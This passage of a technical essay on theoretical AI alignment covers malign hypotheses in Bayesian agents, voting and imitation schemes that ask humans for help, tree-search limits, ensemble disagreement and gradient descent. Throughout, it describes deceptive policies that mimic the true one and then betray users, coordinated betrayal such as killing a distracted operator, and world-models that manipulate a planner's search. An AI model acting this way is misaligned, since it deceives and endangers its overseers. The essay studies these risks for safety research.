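But Cohen didn't think most learning would be like this. If the agent's first observation were a paragraph of text, he expected that at least half of the hypotheses that started with more weight than the truth would predict something else. Questions would keep eliminating large groups of hypotheses until the only serious rivals left could predict well but went wrong on purpose. After that, the number of further questions would depend on p(malign)/p(true).

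#### Kosoy's voting algorithm

Kosoy sketched an algorithm that roughly matches this figure. There are two possible actions, and each hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The designer knows an upper limit for p(malign) and a lower limit for p(true), and discards every hypothesis whose weight is below the lower limit. At each step, the agent adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict each action. It acts if one action's total exceeds the other's by more than p(malign), or if all the hypotheses agree. Otherwise it asks, and it eliminates every hypothesis that predicted the wrong answer.

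This table shows four possible votes when p(malign) is 0.01 and p(true) is 0.001.

| Weight for action 1 | Weight for action 0 | Lead | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.300 | Takes action 1 |
| 0.352 | 0.348 | 0.004 | Asks; the answer removes about half the weight |
| 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.007 | Asks; the answer removes at least 0.001 |
| 0.008 | 0 | 0.008 | Takes action 1, because no remaining hypothesis disagrees |

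While a lot of weight remains, each question removes about half of it. Once the total is close to p(malign), a question may remove only one hypothesis, but each hypothesis has at least as much weight as the lower limit for p(true). Leaving out constant factors, the agent therefore asks about

log₂(1/p(malign)) + p(malign)/p(true)

questions over its lifetime. With the figures in the table, that is 7 + 10 = 17. But Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean about 10³⁰ questions. A person who answered a billion questions per second would need about 40 trillion years.

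Christiano agreed that the algorithm settled the question for Bayesian predictors and predictable humans. If the human sometimes acts at random, a malign hypothesis can change the probabilities slightly, which is harder to detect. In that case, he expected the number of questions to grow with the square of the ratio, to about 100 for a ratio of 10 and about 10⁶⁰ for a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰.

Unlike the imitator, the agent in the first row of the table acts even though hypotheses with a weight of 0.3 disagree, and the true hypothesis might be one of them. A lead larger than p(malign) guarantees only that the agent would have done the same without the malign hypotheses. Kosoy assumed that a predictor with no malign hypotheses is safe, but wanted a formal justification. She noted elsewhere in the discussion that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless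 hypothesis.

Sampling only a few hypotheses makes the vote less reliable. When the two sides are close and little weight has been eliminated, the agent needs about 38,000 random draws to estimate the lead to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. With ten draws, the estimate is typically off by about 0.3, or 30 times the margin that is supposed to keep the malign hypotheses from deciding the vote.

### How large is the ratio?

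Cohen expected p(malign)/p(true) to be small because, as in the BoMAI discussion, planning a betrayal should add to a program's length. Christiano still disagreed. He said that if a realistic model takes a trillion bits to describe, it would not be surprising for the intended model to need 100 bits more than a malign one. That is a difference of one part in ten billion, but it gives the malign model 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight.

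Cohen then pointed out that a single hypothesis with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the truth still takes only one question to eliminate. A large ratio requires many questions only if the weight is spread over many hypotheses that go wrong at different times. Christiano answered that if one malign program is 100 bits shorter than the intended program, there should be about 2¹⁰⁰ malign programs shorter than the intended one, because there are about that many ways to fill the spare bits. Cohen accepted this. If the spare bits do nothing, these programs all behave identically and one question eliminates them. But the bits could specify different aims or times to betray, and then the agent might need a separate question for each program.

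Kosoy at first argued that a large ratio would mean we were almost certainly living in a malign simulation, which would make AI risk a minor concern by comparison. She later withdrew this argument. An honest hypothesis has to specify where in the universe the agent's observations come from, which may take many bits. A malign hypothesis can use fewer bits because its simulated reasoners would look for agents whose decisions are worth influencing, which narrows down the possible locations.

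She proposed changing the prior. It would still choose the laws of physics by program length, but it would choose the rule that extracts the observations by generating a large machine at random. Every hypothesis would then have plenty of room for a complicated extraction rule, so a malign hypothesis would gain little from a short one. Christiano found this "kind of scary" because any remaining flaw in the prior might be exploitable. Kosoy was more optimistic, arguing that reasoners who evolved in a universe favoured by some bias would tend to share that bias and therefore aim at similar universes instead of ours.

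### Running one hypothesis at a time

Christiano also thought that efficient algorithms would probably run a single hypothesis most of the time. He estimated that running enough hypotheses for Kosoy's vote would multiply the computation needed for each prediction by p(malign)/p(true). Even a tenfold increase would put developers under pressure to skip the vote.

Kosoy replied that an efficient learner can probably consider several plausible hypotheses. A malign hypothesis is an efficient algorithm, and its simulated reasoners know about both their own world and the one they are trying to influence. If they can consider both, a competitive learner should be able to as well. Christiano was not convinced, because the simulated reasoners only have to think about a short list of possibilities, while the learner has to search a huge class of hypotheses. Kosoy thought it would be enough for the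 learner not to miss the true hypothesis. She hoped that a learner that finds a hypothesis would also find whatever that hypothesis has found, but she didn't know how to prove this.

Cohen argued that intelligence requires considering several hypotheses. A listener has to consider more than one meaning even to understand an ambiguous remark, and perhaps ask which one the speaker intended. This is a good reason to expect a capable system to represent alternatives somewhere. But if they are all inside one trained model, a safety rule that compares separate hypotheses cannot be applied to them.

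### Could malign hypotheses coordinate?

The number of questions also depends on when the malign hypotheses betray the user. If they all do so at the same moment, one question eliminates them all, but if each does so at a different moment, the agent may need a question for each. Cohen expected many of the betrayals to fall at the same few moments, because some decisions matter much more than others. Spreading them out would use up the operators' patience, but only the hypotheses that waited longest would benefit.

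Christiano objected that a moment becomes less attractive for betrayal when malign hypotheses crowd around it, because the agent is more likely to ask for help then. If there are two billion malign hypotheses and the operators will answer only a billion questions, the agent must have at most an even chance of asking at some of the two billion best opportunities for betrayal. Cohen replied that the agent asks because hypotheses disagree, so a betrayal at any moment makes it ask as long as the true policy is in the top set. The simulated reasoners would know this, and none would have a reason to betray first and be eliminated for the benefit of the rest.

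Hubinger thought that treacherous policies might be able to coordinate by all copying the true policy until it dropped out of the top set, then betraying the user together. Cohen replied, based on the betting argument, that copying the true policy can't push it out. The true policy stays in the set if α, the imitator's threshold for its top set, is low enough, but it may be missing from the start if α is too high.

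#### A unanimous sample of ten thousand

Koen Holtman, another participant, gave an example of what can happen when α is too high. He imagined ten billion equally likely policies, only one of which is the human operator's. All the others behave well because the operator has a hammer and will smash the agent if it misbehaves. When the operator eventually gets distracted, these other policies all choose the action that kills the operator. They don't need to communicate or share a final goal, because removing the operator helps with almost any goal.

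With α = 10⁻⁴, the imitator keeps 10,000 of the ten billion policies and has a one-in-a-million chance of including the true one. The policies in the top set then almost certainly all agree, so the imitator kills the operator without asking for help. With α = 10⁻¹¹, it keeps all ten billion and asks for help. The theorem in Cohen and colleagues gives no guarantee for α = 10⁻⁴, because that is a million times larger than the true policy's weight of 10⁻¹⁰.

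Deferring when no hypothesis has enough weight would also prevent this disaster. Each of the ten billion policies has a weight far below 0.001, so an imitator that kept only policies above that level would keep none and would defer.

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano worried that if many systems relied on deferring, they might all stop and wait for human help at the same time. Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that would work out how to organize the world safely, rather than putting such systems in charge of trillions of robots.

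### Do neural ensembles disagree where they should?

The usual practical substitute for a posterior sample is a deep ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately from different random starting points. If the networks disagree about a case, the agent can ask for help. Kosoy suggested something similar in 2021. Hubinger replied that networks trained by the same process tend to make highly correlated predictions, and that the correlation would probably increase as the networks got larger. Cohen agreed that ensembles might share errors and said he claimed to have solved the problem only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

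*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) describes deep ensembles as a robust source of uncertainty estimates when the data change. It tests BatchEnsemble, a smaller alternative whose members share most of their parameters. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, ten separate networks need ten million parameters, while BatchEnsemble needs about 1.02 million. An ensemble is useful because its members disagree, but sharing parameters left BatchEnsemble's members with so little disagreement on a standard set of small photographs that the method performed almost exactly like a single network.

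Separate training doesn't always produce varied predictions either. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of networks that process graphs, such as molecules and road maps. In well-known image-recognition studies, an ensemble gives the correct answers about 20% more probability than a single network. For graphs, the gain was below 1% on classification tasks and typically about 5% when predicting numbers. The networks made very similar predictions, and an ensemble of ten was hardly better than one of five. The ensembles also did no better when the test data differed from the training data.

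Vieira and colleagues link this to how graph networks repeatedly combine information from neighbouring points, which smooths out differences. That cause is specific to graph networks, but Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found a similar loss of disagreement in image networks as they grew. Kirsch suggests that a large network may already behave like an average of many smaller ones, and averages differ from each other less than their parts do. Splitting large networks into smaller ones restored some of the disagreement. The July 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still lists as an open question whether anyone can counteract this collapse without the computation that full ensembles require.

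#### Different companies, same wrong answers

A designer might get more variety by using models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing an ensemble's models with better ones could therefore make its remaining errors harder to notice.

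*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement among 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same incorrect option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

How often the agent errs depends heavily on how it handles disagreement among the models. The majority vote was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, and in nearly all of those cases at least one model had the right answer but was outvoted. An agent that asked for help whenever any model disagreed would be wrong without asking on at most 1.6% of the questions. However, it would have to ask much more often, since one weak model's mistake would trigger a question.

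#### When every model is unsure

Disagreement can also miss errors when all the models are unsure in the same way. If five models each give an answer a 50% chance of being right, they agree perfectly, but their average prediction is as uncertain as it can be. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 classifiers, with human reviewers checking 10% of the cases. In all 40 settings, reviewers saw a smaller share of the errors when cases were chosen for the most disagreement than when they were chosen for the most uncertain average prediction, by 13 to 65 percentage points. The data were artificial and the classifiers were simple formulas, so the size of the effect may differ for trained networks.

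The conservative imitator has this limitation by design. If every policy in its top set gives two actions a 50% chance each, it picks one at random without asking the demonstrator. This is correct if the true policy is in the set, because then the demonstrator also chooses at random. In an ensemble that lacks the true policy, the same prediction might only mean that none of the networks has learned what the demonstrator would do.

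All these experiments measure ordinary mistakes. They would not detect a malign model that copied the others until a chosen moment, because it would look like a reliable member of the ensemble.

#### A guarantee that doesn't need a posterior

Some results about a handful of models can be proved without treating the models as a sample from a posterior. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) starts with k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without specifying which. Its algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and computes each of the k models' probability of producing that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it rejects the output, it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer.

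For any set of unsafe outputs, the algorithm's probability of producing one is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. If three out of five models each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing something unsafe, then with s = 3 and R = 10 the algorithm's chance is at most one in 100,000 per prompt, whatever the other two models do. If s and R are both 1, the algorithm gives each output the lowest probability that any model assigns to it and abstains with the probability left over. The conservative imitator follows the same rule, except that it asks instead of abstaining.

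How often sampling fails to produce an answer depends on how much the models overlap. The overlap is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to each possible output, summed over all outputs. If the overlap is 0.3, ten attempts fail to produce an answer about 3% of the time, but if it is 0.01, they fail 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, because there are many ways to word the same answer.

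The theorem also doesn't help when fewer than s of the models are safe. An attacker would have to plant the same hidden trigger in more than k − s of the models to exploit it, which could be difficult if different companies trained them. But some prompts that get around one model's safety training also work on many others, and such a prompt may leave fewer than s models safe.

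## What changes when exact planning becomes limited search?

An agent with good hypotheses still has to find a good plan, and any agent that can be built has time to simulate only a few of the possible futures. Limited search makes particular kinds of mistakes, and the proofs rely on the planner in different ways, so a weaker planner isn't necessarily safer, even though it is worse at pursuing any goal.

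### Planning by simulation

The planner that Veness and colleagues built for their approximation of AIXI is called ρUCT. It is a version of UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), a popular form of Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible futures, which branches at each action and at each response. Every simulation adds a little to the tree in four phases:

1. Selection: The search moves down the tree from the present. Where the agent has to act, it picks the action with the highest score. Where the world has to respond, it draws a response at random from the world-model.
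2. Expansion: When the search reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new point there.
3. Simulation: From that point, it picks actions at random and draws responses from the world-model until it reaches the planning horizon.
4. Backpropagation: It adds up the rewards along the path and updates the average reward stored at every point it passed through.

An action's score in the first phase is

average reward + C · √(ln T / n).

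T is the number of simulations that have reached this point, n is the number that then tried this action, and C is a constant the designer chooses. The average is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. Suppose C is 1 and the search has tried action A 80 times, with an average of 0.60, and action B 20 times, with an average of 0.50. A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.98, so the next simulation tries B. When time runs out, the agent ignores the bonus and takes the action with the highest average, which is A.

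UCT normally plans from a description of the current state. ρUCT uses the agent's whole history instead, and it updates the mixture of hypotheses inside each simulation as if the simulated responses were real. The search can therefore find actions that are worth taking for the information they would provide.

The averages tend to be too low for plans that need careful follow-through, because they include simulations in which the search tried a bad second step, and because the simulated agent acts at random beyond the edge of the tree. Veness and colleagues point out that the random actions stop mattering once the tree covers every future up to the horizon, but matter a great deal when search time is short.

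### How many simulations are enough?

Veness and colleagues take their convergence result for ρUCT from the 2006 paper that introduced UCT. Shah (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, showed that the 2006 proof is incomplete because it treats the rewards seen at a point in the tree as independent, when they depend on what the search is currently choosing further down. Shah's analysis restores the result for a version whose bonus grows as a power of T instead of a logarithm. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), that analysis covers only deterministic environments, and later work extended it to stochastic ones. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) also replaces the logarithm, because logarithmic bonuses are not enough to prove convergence.

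The logarithmic bonus makes the search return to every branch eventually, but this can take a long time. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a chain of D choices. At each choice, the agent can either leave the chain and collect a reward or continue. Leaving at the first choice gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, leaving at the second gives 1 − 2/D, and so on. The agent gets a reward of 1 only if it continues to the end.

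With 16 choices, the first exit gives a reward of about 0.94. Early simulations that continue past it soon leave the chain further down for a smaller reward, so continuing looks worse than leaving. The search tries continuing again only when the bonus has grown enough to cover the difference, which takes a long time because the bonus depends on a logarithm. The same delay occurs at each later choice, and the delays compound.

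*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof and extends the proof to the search used in AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The lower limits in the table are calculated from the paper's formulas and do not match its worked examples.

| Search rule | Choices in the chain | Paths in a full tree of that depth | Simulations before the search first finds the best path |
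|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | 16 | 65,536 | At least 8 × 10¹³ |
| UCT | 18 | 262,144 | At least a number with 6 × 10¹⁸ digits |
| UCT with a square-root bonus | 20 | About 1 million | At least 524,288 |
| UCT with a square-root bonus | 32 | About 4 billion | At least 10³⁰⁸ |
| AlphaZero's rule | 20 | About 1 million | At least 10⁷⁷ |

The correction makes a large difference for short chains. Coquelin and Munos had given a figure of 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ for the square-root bonus with 20 choices. The AlphaZero result assumes that the program's trained network rates both actions as equally promising at every choice, so the search could reach the end much sooner if the network rated continuing higher. Orseau and Munos acknowledge that a search would also escape the trap if it recorded which branches it had finished.

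When the search fails in this chain, it loses little, since it gets a reward of 0.94 instead of the possible 1. But if every early exit gave half as much reward, the search would lose more than half of the available reward, and the same argument would apply to a slightly longer chain.

Coquelin and Munos also offer safer versions of UCT. One multiplies the bonus near the start of the tree by a factor that grows exponentially with the tree's depth, reaching about 77 million for a tree 20 choices deep. This gives a guarantee for every tree, but the search then spends an exponentially long time trying both first actions almost equally, even if one always leads to a reward of 0 and the other to a reward of 1. Real problems are often easier than the worst case. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues that such results do not explain why UCT plays games such as Go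 so well with a limited number of simulations. The results do rule out a general guarantee that UCT will come close to the best plan in every world-model.

### BoMAI with a weaker planner

The proof by Cohen and colleagues that BoMAI's model becomes benign holds for any policy, so it should still hold under tree search if inference stays exact. But the proof relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which applies to models that are accurate under the policy the agent actually follows, and a different planner produces a different policy. Suppose the planner is so poor that it prints the same greeting in every episode. A model then counts as accurate if it predicts how the operator answers that greeting, even if it is wrong about everything else. Many more models meet that standard, and some of them may be both small and non-benign. The theorem still holds if the assumption does, but the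 assumption is less plausible for an agent that tries few different actions.

BoMAI's other main theorem, that it eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, does depend on the planner. The argument first shows that the model becomes accurate about both the reward BoMAI's own plan will earn and the reward the mentor would earn. It then relies on BoMAI choosing the plan with the highest predicted reward, which must be at least as high as the reward predicted for the mentor's behaviour. This last step fails under limited search, because the search may miss the best plan and return one with a lower predicted reward than the mentor's behaviour.

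However, if the search always finds a plan within δ of the best according to the model, the same three steps show that BoMAI eventually earns at most δ less than the mentor. The chain shows how hard it can be to guarantee a small δ.

An agent with accurate beliefs but a poor planner would also stop calling on the mentor while still performing worse than the mentor would. BoMAI hands over to the mentor when it expects to learn something, and the proof that these handovers become rare does not depend on how well BoMAI plans.

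Cohen and colleagues call an agent unambitious if it plans with a benign world-model, but such an agent may not stay unambitious when its search is limited. If the search merely samples too few futures, BoMAI may choose a plan that earns less reward in the room, but it has no reason to favour plans that affect the outside world. A planner like AlphaZero's, however, judges distant positions with a trained estimate of their value. If developers trained that estimate on rewards from many episodes, it could rate a position highly because of rewards that come after the door opens. The agent would then have a reason to influence the outside world even though its world-model was benign.

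### The pessimistic agent needs only a zero

The pessimistic agent's safety proof uses the planner only to give any action that causes the event E a worst-case value of zero. When the agent simulates such an action in μ_E, the rewards add up to exactly zero no matter which actions the search tries afterwards, how random they are, or how far ahead it looks. A single simulation therefore gives the exact value, and the bound on the probability of causing E is the same as with exact planning, as long as μ_E is in the top set. This follows from Cohen and Hutter's proof, though they do not state it as a theorem.

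The result requires the agent to simulate every action it might choose in every model in the top set, and to keep each model's results separate. With 1,000 models and 1,000 candidate actions, this takes at least a million simulations per decision, which is manageable if the models are fast. ρUCT does not meet the requirement because it draws responses from the mixture, where a μ_E with a weight of 0.001 lowers an action's average by at most 0.001.

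#### Where a learned estimate breaks the proof

A trained value estimate can undo all of this. Suppose the agent searches ten steps ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the reward after that. The network was trained only on histories in which E never happened, so it outputs its usual 0.6. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, the action that causes E gets a value of 0.54 in μ_E, when it should get zero. If the cautious alternative has a worst-case value of 0.5, the agent chooses the action that causes E.

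The search could avoid this failure by treating a simulated reward of zero as permanent and skipping the network's estimate from then on. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards are never zero, so this rule changes nothing in simulations of the true environment. In other models, it can only lower an estimate, which makes the agent more cautious.

Small errors are a problem even without a network. The agent defers when its best worst-case value is exactly zero, so a planner that returned 0.001 for every dangerous action would never trigger that rule. A designer who expects errors would have to make the agent defer whenever this value is below a small positive threshold, and the agent would then ask more questions.

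#### Driving towards a cliff

The theorem exempts the mentor's actions, so a short-sighted planner can accidentally cause a disaster that the theorem doesn't cover. Imagine an agent driving a car that needs five steps to stop. The agent looks only three steps ahead and has no estimate of what comes later, so it speeds towards a cliff until the edge is within three steps. By then, every available action sends the car over, so every action has a worst-case value of zero and the agent hands the controls to the mentor.

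The theorem is still true here, since formally the mentor takes the last action. An exact planner would probably have braked. With the same 1% discount, going over the edge after five steps loses about 95% of the total value in μ_E, so the planner would prefer almost any other plan. Random simulations that ran all the way to the horizon would also reveal the drop. A second hypothesis, in which rewards stop once the car is going too fast to stop, could also prevent the fall, but it starts with less weight because that event takes a longer program to describe.

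A malign hypothesis might cause something similar on purpose. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 forum post about optimizers that arise inside learning systems, discusses agents that ask for help when their hypotheses disagree. The post points out that malign hypotheses then control when the agent asks. They could make a self-driving car ask for help during an emergency manoeuvre, or wait until asking would itself set off a harmful chain of events. The post describes this as the most serious objection to the approach.

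#### Cohen and Hutter's own approximation

In Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for an approximate version of their agent, the agent still asks the mentor when its worst-case value is zero. After finding the top set, the algorithm lists every possible future up to the horizon that ε allows and adds up the discounted rewards in each. Working backwards from the last step, it gives each action the lowest average value that any model in the top set predicts, and assumes the agent will pick the action with the highest such value. For the present step, this gives an action and its worst-case value.

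If not, the algorithm compares this value with the mentor's, using one sampled world-model and one sampled model of the mentor, as in the original definition. To draw each sample, it picks a random number between 0 and 1 and adds up the models' weights, starting with the most probable model, until the total passes that number.

The algorithm is more pessimistic than the agent in the theorems because it picks the worst model separately at each step. Suppose a plan's expected reward is 0.9 on the first step and 0.1 on the second under Model A, and the reverse under Model B. The total is 1.0 under both models, so that is the plan's worst case under the original definition. The algorithm instead adds B's 0.1 for the first step to A's 0.1 for the second and gets 0.2. For plans like this, its estimate is too low by much more than ε.

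This error makes the agent more cautious. An action that causes E still gets a value of zero, because the algorithm can pick the model μ_E at each step. But the agent may ask for help even when no single model predicts a bad outcome, and Cohen and Hutter's proof that it eventually stops asking applies to the original definition.

The algorithm is also no faster than exact planning, since it lists every future. A practical version would replace the list with simulations. Estimating the mentor's value this way is easy because the agent only has to follow one policy in one world-model, and averaging 1,000 simulations gives a standard error of at most 0.016. Finding the plan with the best worst case is difficult, but the agent can do it badly and still be safe. If the search overlooks good plans, the agent's own worst-case value comes out lower and it defers to the mentor more often, a safeguard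 that BoMAI lacks.

The conservative imitator has no planner at all, so nothing in its proof changes.

### The best-looking plan is usually overrated

The zeros in μ_E are exact, but most estimates are not, and choosing the plan with the highest estimate favours plans that the agent overestimates. Suppose several plans are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The more plans the agent compares, the more the highest estimate exceeds the plan's true value on average.

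| Plans compared | Average overestimate for the best-looking plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 |

When the plans are equally good, this only makes the agent overconfident. It does more harm when the agent can estimate the value of some plans more accurately than others. Suppose there are 1,000 familiar plans worth 0.6, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 0.03, and 1,000 unfamiliar plans worth 0.4, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 0.15. The highest estimate is about 0.70 for the familiar plans and 0.89 for the unfamiliar ones, so the agent usually chooses an unfamiliar plan and gets 0.4. With only ten plans of each kind, the highest estimates are about 0.65 and 0.63, so the agent chooses a familiar plan more often and does better on average than it would with the wider search.

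*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues that beliefs can be excellent for prediction and still be dangerous to plan with. Rare errors do little harm to a predictor if they are scattered at random, but they can be catastrophic if something selects them. A planner that searches for the highest-value plan selects them even when no hypothesis has any aims. The post suggests studying planners that do not fully trust their beliefs.

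Tree search corrects some of these errors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average of 25 simulations can have a standard error as large as 0.1. When a plan looks good by luck, the search simulates it more often, which brings its average back down. The search cannot correct an error that every simulation repeats, such as a mistake in the world-model or in a trained estimate of value. It will keep simulating the affected plan, and the average will settle on the wrong value. Trained world-models contain many errors of this kind, as the next section describes.

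Pessimism also helps here. Suppose the agent estimates each plan separately in ten models and uses the lowest result. If the ten errors are independent, the agent overestimates the best-looking of a million equally good plans by only about 0.07 instead of 0.49, because all ten estimates of a plan must be too high for the lowest to be too high. Pessimism protects much less if the models share a mistake or the agent uses one trained estimate of value for all of them.

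### Could a hypothesis manipulate the search?

The search errors discussed so far have been accidental. In the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, one commenter argued that the inner alignment problem consists entirely of deliberate manipulation of an imperfect search. Outer alignment usually means giving a system the right objective, and inner alignment means making sure the resulting system really pursues it. Malign hypotheses are an inner alignment problem under these definitions, but the commenter disagreed with that classification.

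The argument begins with a villain called Dr Nefarious, who wants to influence anyone who tries to predict him. Suppose we need to know what he will do, and we ask our model. He can influence us through any informative answer by choosing what to do, and an uninformative answer is useless to us. The commenter said we had not worked out what we wanted the model to do. That is a problem with the objective, even though it looks as if a malign agent inside the model caused it.

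The commenter then argued that an objective means nothing without the data and the prior. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" in a classifier's training data has the same effect as swapping them in its objective. So "the right objective" has to include the right data and the right prior. If a designer gets all three right, the best possible solution is safe by definition. The only remaining risk is that the search fails to find that solution and something inside the system exploits the failure.

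The post's author replied that a problem can belong to both categories, and that malign hypotheses in the prior need a solution whatever we call them. The author also doubted that most learning is a search for the best solution to a well-defined problem. There is often too little information to score the options, and how an algorithm fills the gaps depends on both its prior and its search method. The commenter answered that if a problem is both inner and outer, we have to solve the outer part anyway, which leaves only the exploitation of imperfect search. By the end, the author was largely persuaded that it might help to separate how a system handles uncertainty from what its goal refers to.

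The commenter's classification fits the three safety proofs well. Each proof relies on a prior or a decision rule under which exact computation is safe, which is outer alignment in the commenter's sense. Replacing the exact planner with limited search makes the commenter's other problem possible. The classification does not make outer alignment any easier, since nobody has a prior that is known to be right.

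One way a world-model could exploit ρUCT is through its running time. ρUCT keeps simulating until it reaches its time limit. If a simulation normally takes a millisecond and the agent has one second, it gets about 1,000 simulations. A world-model that took a full second to simulate one particular kind of plan would end the search the first time ρUCT tried such a plan. The model's predictions could all be correct, and it could be benign by Cohen and colleagues' definition, because the definition restricts only the probabilities of rewards. An exact planner would choose the same plan however slowly the model ran.

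The designer can close this gap by fixing the number of simulations in advance and supplying fresh random bits for each one. The search then depends only on the model's probabilities, so a malign hypothesis can influence it no more than an honest one with the same probabilities.

Limited search also makes it easier for a malign hypothesis to mislead the agent. To mislead an exact planner, the hypothesis must give its preferred plan the highest value. A limited planner may choose that plan even if the model gives an honest plan a higher value, provided the honest plan lies at the end of a chain like Coquelin and Munos's. An inspector who checked the model's value for the honest plan would see the correct value, but the planner would still never reach that plan.

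This makes it harder to follow Christiano's suggestion of writing the planner's abilities into the theorem. If the theorem assumed that the planner always comes within δ of the best plan, UCT would not meet that assumption with any feasible number of simulations, and the versions that would meet it need exponentially more simulations as depth grows. The pessimistic agent's safety proof requires much less, because the planner only has to recognize a zero that appears on the next step.

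## Do trained neural networks behave like the learner in the proofs?

The learner in the proofs weighs many hypotheses at once. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts a single network. It calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the network's errors, then changes every parameter slightly to reduce those errors. Training produces one set of parameters, not a weighted set of hypotheses.

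### The dispute over Cohen's result

Cohen presented the conservative imitator in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", objected that Cohen had "assumed the entire inner alignment problem away". Hubinger thought the proof assumed the trained model was a perfect Bayesian. He said the problem is that, in practice, nobody can control what sort of model training produces.

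Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the Bayesian updating represents the training process. The updating selects among models of the demonstrator, some of which may be optimizers with their own aims, and Cohen's algorithm limits the harm if a bad one is selected. Hubinger accepted that he had misread the set-up and withdrew his comment, but he still thought most of the danger comes from how gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. Shah agreed that the result mostly doesn't address what makes inner alignment risky in practice.

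Kosoy called Hubinger's original criticism "completely unfair". Malign hypotheses are a problem even for a perfect Bayesian, so she considered solving that case real progress. In her view, the lack of a good mathematical theory of deep learning is a separate, broader problem that researchers outside AI safety were already working on. Hubinger answered that nearly all the existential risk comes from that broader problem. Another commenter warned against treating the two problems as one, because networks can fail in new situations even when they contain no optimizer, as Model A does in the lever example.

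In his technical argument, Hubinger expected developers to get more from gradient descent than from anything resembling a full Bayesian search, however much computing power they had. But gradient descent is a local search that only moves from one network to a similar one, so it finds whichever good predictor is easiest to reach. He compared this to using only the MAP (single most probable) model. If a malign network is easier to reach than an honest one, gradient descent will find the malign one even though the honest one exists.

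Kosoy thought the contrast was too sharp. She expected any effective learner to approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense that it needs little data to learn whatever a sufficiently rich prior favours. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be roughly Bayesian at some level, but doubted that error bounds would follow.

Of the three agents, BoMAI most resembles a trained network in that it uses a single model, but its proof requires a prior chosen by the designer, with the severe memory penalty. When several networks fit the data equally well, the one gradient descent finds depends on the architecture, the starting point and the training settings. Nobody has shown that these together impose such a penalty.

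#### Would an honest network be as easy to find?

Kosoy argued that a training process able to find a malign network should also be able to find a safe one. A network that predicts well on purpose and then gives a false prediction must contain the information that the prediction is false. Another network could use the same information to abstain when in doubt.

Hubinger replied with a simple model in which two networks both choose their outputs by searching for whatever best serves a goal, and differ only in the goal. The difference in the networks' complexity is then roughly the difference in their goals' complexity. The honest network's goal must be the whole intended objective, which may be complicated, while the deceptive network can have almost any simple goal, because it performs well in training in order to pursue that goal later.

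Kosoy answered that her objective, which rewards correct predictions and gives zero for abstaining, was not complicated. They then disagreed about training on artificial environments (see the section on realizability).

### Can a network update without a list?

Hubinger's first reading, in which the trained network is itself the Bayesian, has turned out to describe some networks well. The lamp example shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer produces training records by picking one of the three lamp programs, with odds of 8:4:1, and running it. The network reads each record one morning at a time and predicts the lamp's state the next morning. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The Bayesian mixture's predictions give the lowest possible average loss, so the best network gives an 80% chance of "on" after ten mornings with the lamp on. Its parameters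 are fixed after training, so the updating happens in its internal activity as it reads more of the record.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used this method to approximate the universal prior. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, keeping at most 256 symbols of output. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, for 500,000 steps with 128 sequences per step, and tested them on 6,000 sequences.

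They also trained networks on a simpler source, in which the probability of the next bit depends on up to 24 earlier bits. For this source, context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian prediction. The largest Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, matched this ideal. The largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, very nearly matched it.

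The networks can't be compared exactly with the ideal predictor on the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, using a shortened version of the program that produced each sequence. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, which is impressive because they weren't given the programs. But the limit is loose, so we can't tell how close they came to the ideal.

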